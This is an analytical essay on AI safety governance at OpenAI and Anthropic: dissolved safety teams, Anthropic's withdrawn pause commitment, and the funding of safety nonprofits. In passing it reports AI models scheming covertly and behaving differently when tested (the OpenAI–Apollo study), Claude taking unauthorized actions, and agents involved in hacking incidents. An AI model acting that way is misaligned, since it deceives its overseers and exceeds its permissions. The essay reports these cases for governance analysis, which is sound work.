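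The promise about money that OpenAI removed is more informative. In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI still described itself as unconstrained by a need for financial return. By the time Altman signed the filing in November 2024, OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary was five years old and OpenAI had just accepted money from investors who wanted it to become a more ordinary company, so the promise was already out of date. AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI told the tax authority in 2016 that it did not plan to help develop commercial products, but a spokesperson told AP that the mission had stayed the same.

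OpenAI's first deletion, of its promise to share its plans openly, may have been a sensible adaptation. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. Secrecy also helps a company compete, so the deletion fits either motive.

The charity's accounts show that nearly all of its work moved to the subsidiary. It spent $51.5 million in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019, the year it created the subsidiary, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. It had 113 employees in 2018 and one in 2024. OpenAI announced the move, and the charity kept legal control of the subsidiary, so whether the mission also changed depends on how the company used its money and staff.

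### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI created the subsidiary to raise the money that large models required. Investors' profits were capped, in Microsoft's case at 100 times its initial investment. OpenAI stated in its tax return for 2021 that the partnership agreement had to put charitable purposes ahead of maximizing profits.

Investors later wanted ordinary shares. In late 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional company, according to Ebrahim's *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. That December, OpenAI (2024) argued that a successful business would leave the nonprofit better funded and in a stronger position. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities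 in those states, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

The final arrangement turned the charity into the OpenAI Foundation and the business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Its directors must consider the public's interests as well as the shareholders'. The foundation owns 26 percent of the company, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft owns 27 percent, and employees and other investors own the rest.

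The attorneys general secured several conditions:

- The foundation appoints every member of the company's board.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release.
- Under Delaware's terms, the foundation must have at least two directors who are not on the company's board within a year.

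Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, writes that the foundation in effect gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. That fraction describes its ownership better than its control, since it still chooses all the directors. His stronger objection is that in early 2026 all but one of the board members sat on both boards and so had to oversee themselves. He also thinks it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither organization's mission mentions it. The attorneys general can rely on the conditions instead, but the public can't easily tell whether the directors are meeting them.

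Regulators asked more of the California health insurer Health Net when it became a for-profit company in 1992, requiring it to transfer 80 percent of its equity to a separate foundation.

### Superalignment

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to find ways to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions. People could not reliably check such a system's work, so the team planned to build an AI system about as capable as a human researcher and have it do much of the research. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, spread over the four years.

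The team's best-known experiment, published that December, used a weak AI model in place of a human supervisor. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor and came close to the level of GPT-3.5. This suggested that a weak supervisor can draw out some, but not all, of the abilities that a stronger model has and it lacks.

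Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team within days. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. The promise was hard to check because OpenAI had not said how much it would provide each year. It also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which became a shrinking part of the total as the company bought more.

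Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do." The company said it was integrating the team's members into its wider research, and John Schulman, a co-founder, took over alignment work. In August Schulman left for Anthropic, as Leike had done in May. But Schulman said he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. His account and Leike's could both be true if OpenAI was willing to fund this research, but not on the scale it had promised.

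### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The team worked mainly on policy and economics, and OpenAI never promised it a share of its computing power. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

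Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready for AGI. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He said he was leaving to be more independent and publish more freely. The team's economists moved to the company's new chief economist, and its other members joined various teams. Rosie Campbell, one of them, resigned the next month because she thought she could pursue the same aim better from outside.

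Some of the projects went to Mission Alignment, a team OpenAI had announced in September 2024. The team promoted the company's stated mission, so the "alignment" in its name did not refer to technical research on AI. OpenAI disbanded it about sixteen months later and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist." OpenAI told TechCrunch that the change was a routine reorganization at a fast-moving company.

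### David Robinson's departure and the work that continues

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. By early October 2026 he had quit, calling the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

OpenAI still does a good deal of safety work. It formed a safety committee in May 2024, the month it dissolved its Superalignment team, and described the committee in its tax return for that year. Altman was a member until September, when the committee became independent of management. OpenAI adopted the committee's recommendations on subjects such as security and transparency.

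The same return describes deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model on the text of written safety rules so that it can reason about them before it answers. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models, reported using a version of the method against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. In their tests, the o3 model's rate of covert misbehavior fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, though some of the improvement may have come from the model recognizing that it was being tested. This research, reported more than a year after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, addressed the kind of danger that team had studied.

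OpenAI also continues to rate its models under its safety framework, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Commercial pressure and "amoral drift"

Leike's complaint suggests that products took priority. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, offers a more detailed theory of how that happens. It starts from what Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described in 2017 as "amoral drift," the tendency of public companies to give up social commitments over time.

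Suppose a company could earn more by polluting, and a bidder who plans to do so offers its shareholders a high price. Many may dislike pollution, but each owns too few shares to affect the outcome, so each can sell without feeling responsible. The directors foresee this and have the company start polluting to keep the bidder away. Many directors also believe the law requires them to maximize share value. Hart and Zingales's remedies mostly move power from ordinary shareholders to the board or a controlling owner.

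OpenAI had done this by putting a nonprofit board in charge. The chapter argues that this guarded against the wrong people. AI companies need scarce researchers and large technology companies' computing power, and they pay for both partly with stakes in future profits. These employees and suppliers, or "superstakeholders," have both a reason to want higher profits and the power to insist on them.

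The chapter's main example is the OpenAI nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, and Altman was back within five days. The board had legal control but could not use it against people the company could not replace. The foundation's power to appoint directors, which it has held since 2025, may have the same weakness.

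The employees' motives are less clear than the theory suggests. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But the board had barely explained its decision, and many employees may have thought the board was wrecking the company for no good reason.

Commercial pressure explains Superalignment's troubles well, because the team needed computing power that OpenAI could also use for products. It doesn't explain the end of Mission Alignment well, since moving seven people saved almost no money for a company of thousands. Although adding a word to the mission required no commercial sacrifice, commercial pressure also doesn't explain why OpenAI added "safely" in a return it filed in 2023, when chatbot competition was intense.

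### Safety as part of ordinary work

OpenAI said the Superalignment decision would make safety research part of its other research. This can be a good idea. A separate team may write papers that nobody uses, while researchers who work beside the people building a model can change it before release. Deliberative alignment is an example of safety research that went into products.

The risk is that managers will favor safety work that helps with the next release over work on dangers that only later models will pose. Merton's account of displaced goals suggests how this could happen without bad faith, if employees came to treat finishing a safety report as an end in itself. David Robinson's departure counts against the more hopeful view. He worked on the safety reports, so he was well placed to judge how much influence safety had. But his is only one opinion, and Schulman's was more favorable.

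### Teams that depended on their leaders

Zald and Ash expected an organization to be easier to close if others had created it, and OpenAI's safety teams had no income or legal standing of their own. Each team also ended when its leader left or changed jobs, which could happen in a company under no commercial pressure.

But companies usually replace the heads of departments they consider essential. When Sutskever resigned, OpenAI immediately appointed Jakub Pachocki as chief scientist, yet it closed the team that Sutskever and Leike had led. Dependence on their leaders therefore explains when the teams ended and why they were easy to close, but not why OpenAI chose to close them.

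Superalignment was most likely disbanded because competition for computing power helped drive its leaders to leave, and nothing protected the team once they had left. AGI Readiness is harder to judge, because Brundage gave reasons that would apply at almost any company. The end of Mission Alignment may have been the routine reorganization that OpenAI described.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

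Most of the useful evidence is inside OpenAI. The best figure would be the share of computing power that went to safety research each year, whichever team did it. A fall when competition was most intense would suggest commercial pressure, while a steady share after May 2024 would support the company's claim that the work had only moved to other teams.

A list of what the teams' former members were doing a year later would also help. The work continued after the teams closed if most were still at OpenAI working on similar problems, but it probably did not if most had left or moved to products. OpenAI could also compare these teams with others of similar size whose leaders left. If it closed most of those too, safety teams were no more likely than other teams to be closed after losing their leaders.

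Outsiders can at least watch what happens when safety and revenue conflict. If OpenAI delayed a release on its safety committee's orders and lost significant revenue as a result, that would be strong evidence against amoral drift.

### Whether any of this followed a victory

None of the three teams closed because it had succeeded. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team less than a year into its four-year plan, and Brundage left saying that nobody was ready for AGI. Zald and Ash made their prediction about organizations that had reached their goals, so it applies here only by analogy.

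OpenAI's great success was commercial. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought it the money and influence its leaders had wanted as a means to safe and widely shared AI. The worry is goal displacement, in which growth replaces that aim. The record does not show whether this has happened, because leaders who sincerely believed that only a company at the frontier could make AI safe would also raise as much money as possible.

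The promise of 20 percent was a partial victory for the AI safety field, since a leading lab had publicly committed a large amount of computing power to the field's central problem. But no outsider could enforce the promise, and the team meant to use the computing power was gone within a year. OpenAI made its 2025 safety commitments to two state governments, which can sue if it breaks them.

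## Anthropic and its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, promised to stop training or releasing more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. This was a broader promise than OpenAI's offer of computing power. Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026, arguing that one company stopping alone might make the world less safe, but nine months later it delayed its next model anyway. Withdrawing the promise is not necessarily drift, because the promise was only a means of reducing the danger from AI. It would suggest goal displacement if Anthropic withdrew it because staying among the leading companies had become its real aim.

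### Why a safety company builds frontier models

Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, founded the company in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes their plan as a "middle way." In his account, refusing to build powerful AI would leave it to others, including authoritarian governments, and building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic would build it carefully, succeed as a business, and so lead AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top."

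The race works partly through hiring, as Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Rivals can also adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and the public can learn from its analyses of risk. He claims that all this makes the total risk from AI lower than it would be without Anthropic.

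The plan is expensive because frontier models need enormous computing power. By August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to Kahn (2026). Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company's shares began trading on November 19, after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The founding argument implies that this money buys influence over how the whole industry handles the danger. The money also gives employees and investors something to lose, as the German party's treasury and newspapers did for Michels's officials. The displacement Merton described would be hard to notice, even from inside the company, because Anthropic can justify almost any step that keeps it at the frontier as a step toward safety.

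Amodei writes that a leading company can do more to pull others upward, but he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to lead. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one toward safer practices and one toward superintelligence. He also considers its safety standards "woefully inadequate," so he thinks the safety gains don't justify the acceleration.

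### The promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build models at the next level before that level's safeguards were ready. The policy allowed one narrow exception for an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless developer seemed likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent.

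Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the promise to pause but widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate. The new version also replaced fixed tests with a general duty to show that models were well short of the thresholds, and it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed at the time that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and argued that the short interval had led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones.

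Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before it built models at the level below. In May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third-level security had to stop. That month it also put the third-level safeguards into effect, including filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable.

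### What version 3 removed and what replaced it

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic has amended it four times since, and the version in force in December 2026 is 3.4, from July. The main differences from the old policy are these:

| Subject | Until February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, subject to the exception for careless rivals | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing"; it promises to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
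| Security against hackers backed by governments | A commitment for models at later levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards for later models | Set out for two levels beyond current capabilities | Existing safeguards stay; developers in general should make "a strong argument" that risks are contained |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, required once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | A higher threshold, at which Anthropic pursues published goals and recommends a written case to the industry |

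In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as public targets and "not hard commitments." It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic has to explain why the benefits of its models justify their dangers. The reports also cover some models that the company uses internally but has not released. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, can request a review of any report.

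Anthropic has kept to these plans so far. It published a *Risk Report* in August 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met a goal nearly three months early in October by building an automated system to find ways around its filters against biological weapons. But Anthropic chooses the goals and judges its own progress. It also narrowed an internal check in July. It had promised to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and to give the rest a version with minimal cuts.

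The remaining promises to delay appear in an appendix of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). They apply if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at similar cost, but this may not involve a delay.

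Neither promise to delay applies in a close race against one careless competitor. Anthropic worries about this situation most, and it is probably the usual one, since Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Anthropic's case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on every developer, so one developer's promise controls only part of it. Anthropic writes in the policy that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." If three companies are three months apart and the most careful one stops for a year, the dangerous model arrives about three months late at most, and a less careful company builds it. Meanwhile, the company that stopped loses customers, then researchers, and then the advanced models it needs to study safety.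 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone."

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it released version 3.0. It had expected its thresholds to show the world clearly when AI became dangerous, but they proved ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and stronger models had appeared by the time it ended. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND had judged that security able to stop the most capable national hacking agencies was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

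Anthropic could have defined the safeguards for later levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy, and that it preferred to change the promise openly before reaching those levels.

Anthropic also credits the old policy with success. The third-level requirements pushed its staff to build better filters, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks. Eleven other companies now have them, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on the idea. The victory was partial because the practice of publishing a safety framework spread widely, but a binding promise to stop did not.

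The argument about a lone pause is strong, but it assumes that rivals would carry on. Events in 2026 suggest that they might sometimes pause too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer after its models were involved in a hacking incident, and that Anthropic then disclosed a partial pause of several weeks after incidents of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes how Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and required each reassigned team to meet set criteria before going back. Neither company lost its place at the frontier. But both pauses were short and followed embarrassing incidents, so they are little evidence of what would happen if one company paused for a long time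 because of a forecast.

Anthropic's new position resembles Randall Forsberg's nuclear freeze proposal, which asked both superpowers to stop, not just one. According to Fudan University, in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a joint slowdown on the condition that well-resourced labs in several countries took part and outsiders could verify it. But Forsberg wanted a complete halt, while Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for a slower pace.

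### What the critics say

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund criticize the change but accept it on balance. They point out that the old promise was already conditional in principle, because it made an exception for careless rivals. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if others were lax, whereas now it starts from looser ones and tightens them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

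Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have caused a scandal, and keeping it would have shown the world that the danger was serious. A report in which Anthropic admits high risk and justifies going ahead will attract much less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their frameworks without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones. Still, they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep. They suggest that Anthropic could easily have made further promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

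Williams and Freund also noted that a company blaming a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more of this. In his November essay, Amodei proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and a power to block the training of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change was better than hiding it, but he thinks Anthropic broke a promise people had relied on. His best evidence is what the company's employees said. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company,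 recalled more than a dozen times when employees had described the policy as binding. Such assurances helped Anthropic recruit people who worried about AI and answer those who thought the company should not be in the race.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the policy's early text and many staff statements had made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgment. He also said that staff had been able to see discussion of something like the new approach since January 2025. Anthropic announced the change before it took effect, unlike a charity that drifts without telling its donors, but it kept describing the policy as a public commitment for about a year after it began considering an alternative.

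In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the chance of extinction within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk. Hubinger stayed at the company, so two insiders who both took the risk of extinction seriously made opposite decisions, which suggests that the dispute is less about the size of the danger than about whether working at Anthropic reduces it.

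On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, took Coxon's side of that dispute in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Leaving can put pressure on a lab because experienced researchers are scarce, and OpenAI's board learned in 2023 how much power employees have when they threaten to quit together. But if only the most worried people leave, the company loses the staff most likely to object from inside. Zald and Ash expected leaders to grow complacent when members stopped pressing them about the organization's aim, and a steady loss of worried employees could make a lab's leaders complacent in the same way.

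On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the withdrawn promise. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organizers gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week. People with such different views presumably signed for different reasons. The charge of racing is also weak evidence of drift, because Anthropic planned to build frontier models from the start, and it is better understood as an objection to that plan.

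### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the new shareholders

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to hold the company to its mission. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company gave them the power to choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. It also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

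The trustees have gained some authority under version 3 of the policy. Since April 2026 they have been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Most importantly, when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the consent of both the board and the Trust. The case against pausing alone is an argument of this kind, so the trustees could in principle reject it for a particular model.

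The trustees have less say over the policy itself. The board approves any change and only has to consult the Trust, so the trustees could not directly veto the withdrawal of the promise. The board could remove their new powers in the same way. Their main protection is their power to choose directors. Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust will restrain the company much, given its membership and Anthropic's past conduct, though he would rather it existed than not.

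The share sale makes the Trust more important, because Anthropic is now the kind of public company that Hart and Zingales expected to drift. A trust that chooses directors is one possible defense against that drift, but it may be as weak against indispensable employees and suppliers as OpenAI's nonprofit board was.

Anthropic has not yet had to keep its promise to pause over investors' objections, which would be harder than pausing with their approval. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose when Amodei announced the delay to the next model on November 30. Investors may have thought the delay would cost the company little, or expected caution to reduce the risk of lawsuits and harsher laws.

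### What would show that the frontier is still a means

Anthropic's decision to drop the promise, its stated reasons and its safety research do not show whether it wants only to reduce the danger from AI or wants above all to stay in front. A company concerned only with the danger might have dropped the promise for those reasons, but one trying above all to stay in front would also have dropped it and given the same reasons. Both would publish safety research, which attracts good employees.

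Anthropic's founding argument makes the question harder, because the more dangerous AI looks, the more valuable a careful company at the frontier seems to be. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that anyone who believes the race is better with them in it can never decide to leave. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but the policy identifies no finding that would require the company to stop while a careless rival continued.

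If Anthropic published in advance what findings would lead it to pause, that would be good evidence that it still treats being at the frontier as a means to safety. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, has said that he wrote down the circumstances in which he would favor a pause by Anthropic alone. If the company published a similar list, outsiders could check its conduct against it. The list would not need to be legally binding, because people would notice if Anthropic rewrote it just as a model came close to meeting its conditions.

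Anthropic's treatment of its threshold for automated AI research is mildly encouraging. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, the company told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models." The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. It made the disclosure even though it redefined the threshold three times that year, which might suggest that it was trying to avoid meeting it. Karnofsky and his colleagues had argued that the old policy discouraged such admissions because the consequences were so serious, and this admission fits their argument. But by then admitting it no longer required a pause, and the company had investors to inform.

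Anthropic's support for regulation is weaker evidence than it looks. A law that slowed every lab equally would cost Anthropic revenue but wouldn't change its position relative to its competitors. Its support would be more convincing if the law hurt it more than them.

The most direct evidence would be a willingness to fall behind. In June 2026, four days after publishing its call for a coordinated slowdown, Anthropic released a model that topped every major benchmark, according to The Next Web. It has since been more cautious. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It has paused the general release of new advanced models. After training each frontier model,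 it will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and he calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If the delay hurts Anthropic as much as he suggests, it is the best evidence so far that the company will give up some of its competitive position for safety. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and this hurt it in an important way. Six weeks is a modest delay by that standard, and how much it hurts Anthropic will depend on what competitors do.

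Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone the training further if it needs to. That decision will be harder in January if Anthropic's security and alignment still fall short of the standard it set in November and OpenAI is already training its next model.

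## AI safety nonprofits and the people who fund them

OpenAI and Anthropic can fund safety work from sales and investment, but most of the nonprofits that study and criticize them depend on grants from a few rich donors. Many of these nonprofits have grown quickly since governments began to take the danger of AI seriously. One of the oldest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), changed its aim during this period because it had concluded that its own research was failing.

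### MIRI's changes of aim

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of getting smarter-than-human AI to pursue aims that people would endorse.

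Its methods changed several times after that. From about 2006 to 2012 the staff mainly built communities of people interested in extinction risks and careful reasoning. In 2013 they turned to mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner would make decisions, and in 2017 they started a program that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that the 2017 program had "largely failed."

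The staff spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 they made policy and public communication their priority and put research third. Their main goal became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Duleba (2024) described this goal more bluntly in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* as persuading the major powers to "shut down" frontier AI development worldwide.

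MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for the change. The staff had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. This hope came from the field's partial victory. Yudkowsky's article in Time had found a large audience in March 2023, the heads of the leading labs had signed the statement on extinction, and the Senate majority leader had opened a meeting by asking guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI therefore changed course because its own work had failed, but it chose its new direction in response to this outside attention.

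Zald and Ash expected supporters who had given up on a goal to turn sometimes to more radical means. That fits MIRI, which began by trying to speed up AI and now asks governments to stop it. The change is also a clear case of goal succession, since MIRI announced and explained it. MIRI says its underlying purpose, a good long-term future, has not changed. But a purpose that covers both speeding AI up and stopping it rules out very little, which is the problem Mark Moore saw in missions that leaders can restate more abstractly.

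One staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was still the institute's greater strength and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and lab managers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. The institute could afford the experiment, since at the end of 2024 MIRI (2024) reported just over two years of reserves. That was more than it had usually held when asking for money, and it did not run the fundraiser it had planned.

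### How fast the field has grown

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and related subjects. McAleese listed 68 active technical organizations and 45 others, and some appear in both lists. He counted MIRI as a technical group that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy group that started the same year.

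These figures are rough because McAleese estimated staff numbers from organizations' websites. He also included government bodies and some teams inside labs. One academic objected that he had missed many university researchers who work on safety without calling it that. A member of a Cambridge research center replied that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on relevant questions. The undercount of university researchers is probably larger than the overcount at such centers, so the field was likely bigger than 1,100 even then.

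Funding has grown faster than staff. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed slightly more than in all of 2025.

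Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a small grantmaking platform updates regularly, compares the main funders. Its figure for Coefficient in 2025 is higher because it includes a wider set of grants:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
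| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| All funders listed, including smaller ones | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

By these figures, Coefficient provided about 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will provide about 54 percent in 2026. Many of the entries are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The share that depends on Moskovitz is a little higher than Coefficient's, since he paid for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main grant round in 2026.

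Coefficient has encouraged the groups it favors to grow. It gave Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution says Coefficient will be its only funder at first. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users, is to get more than $70 million over two years. MIRI once helped set up an office for Redwood and sent it job applicants.

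### Money from people with a stake in the labs

Much of the new money for AI safety nonprofits comes from shares in the companies they examine. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. It said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience," which includes the safety of AI models. By November it had not published a list of recipients, and safety groups have no way to apply. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the program.

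Anthropic's founders and employees may give far more. All seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the founders' pledges at almost $38 billion in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Some of that will go to global health and other causes, and nobody can compel the founders to pay. Since November they have been able to value their shares on the stock market. The company itself has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, on terms that forbid spending it on elections (Anthropic, 2026).

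Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of its safety claims should have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has pointed out that Anthropic employees socialize with potential reviewers and could become major donors to the reviewers' organizations.

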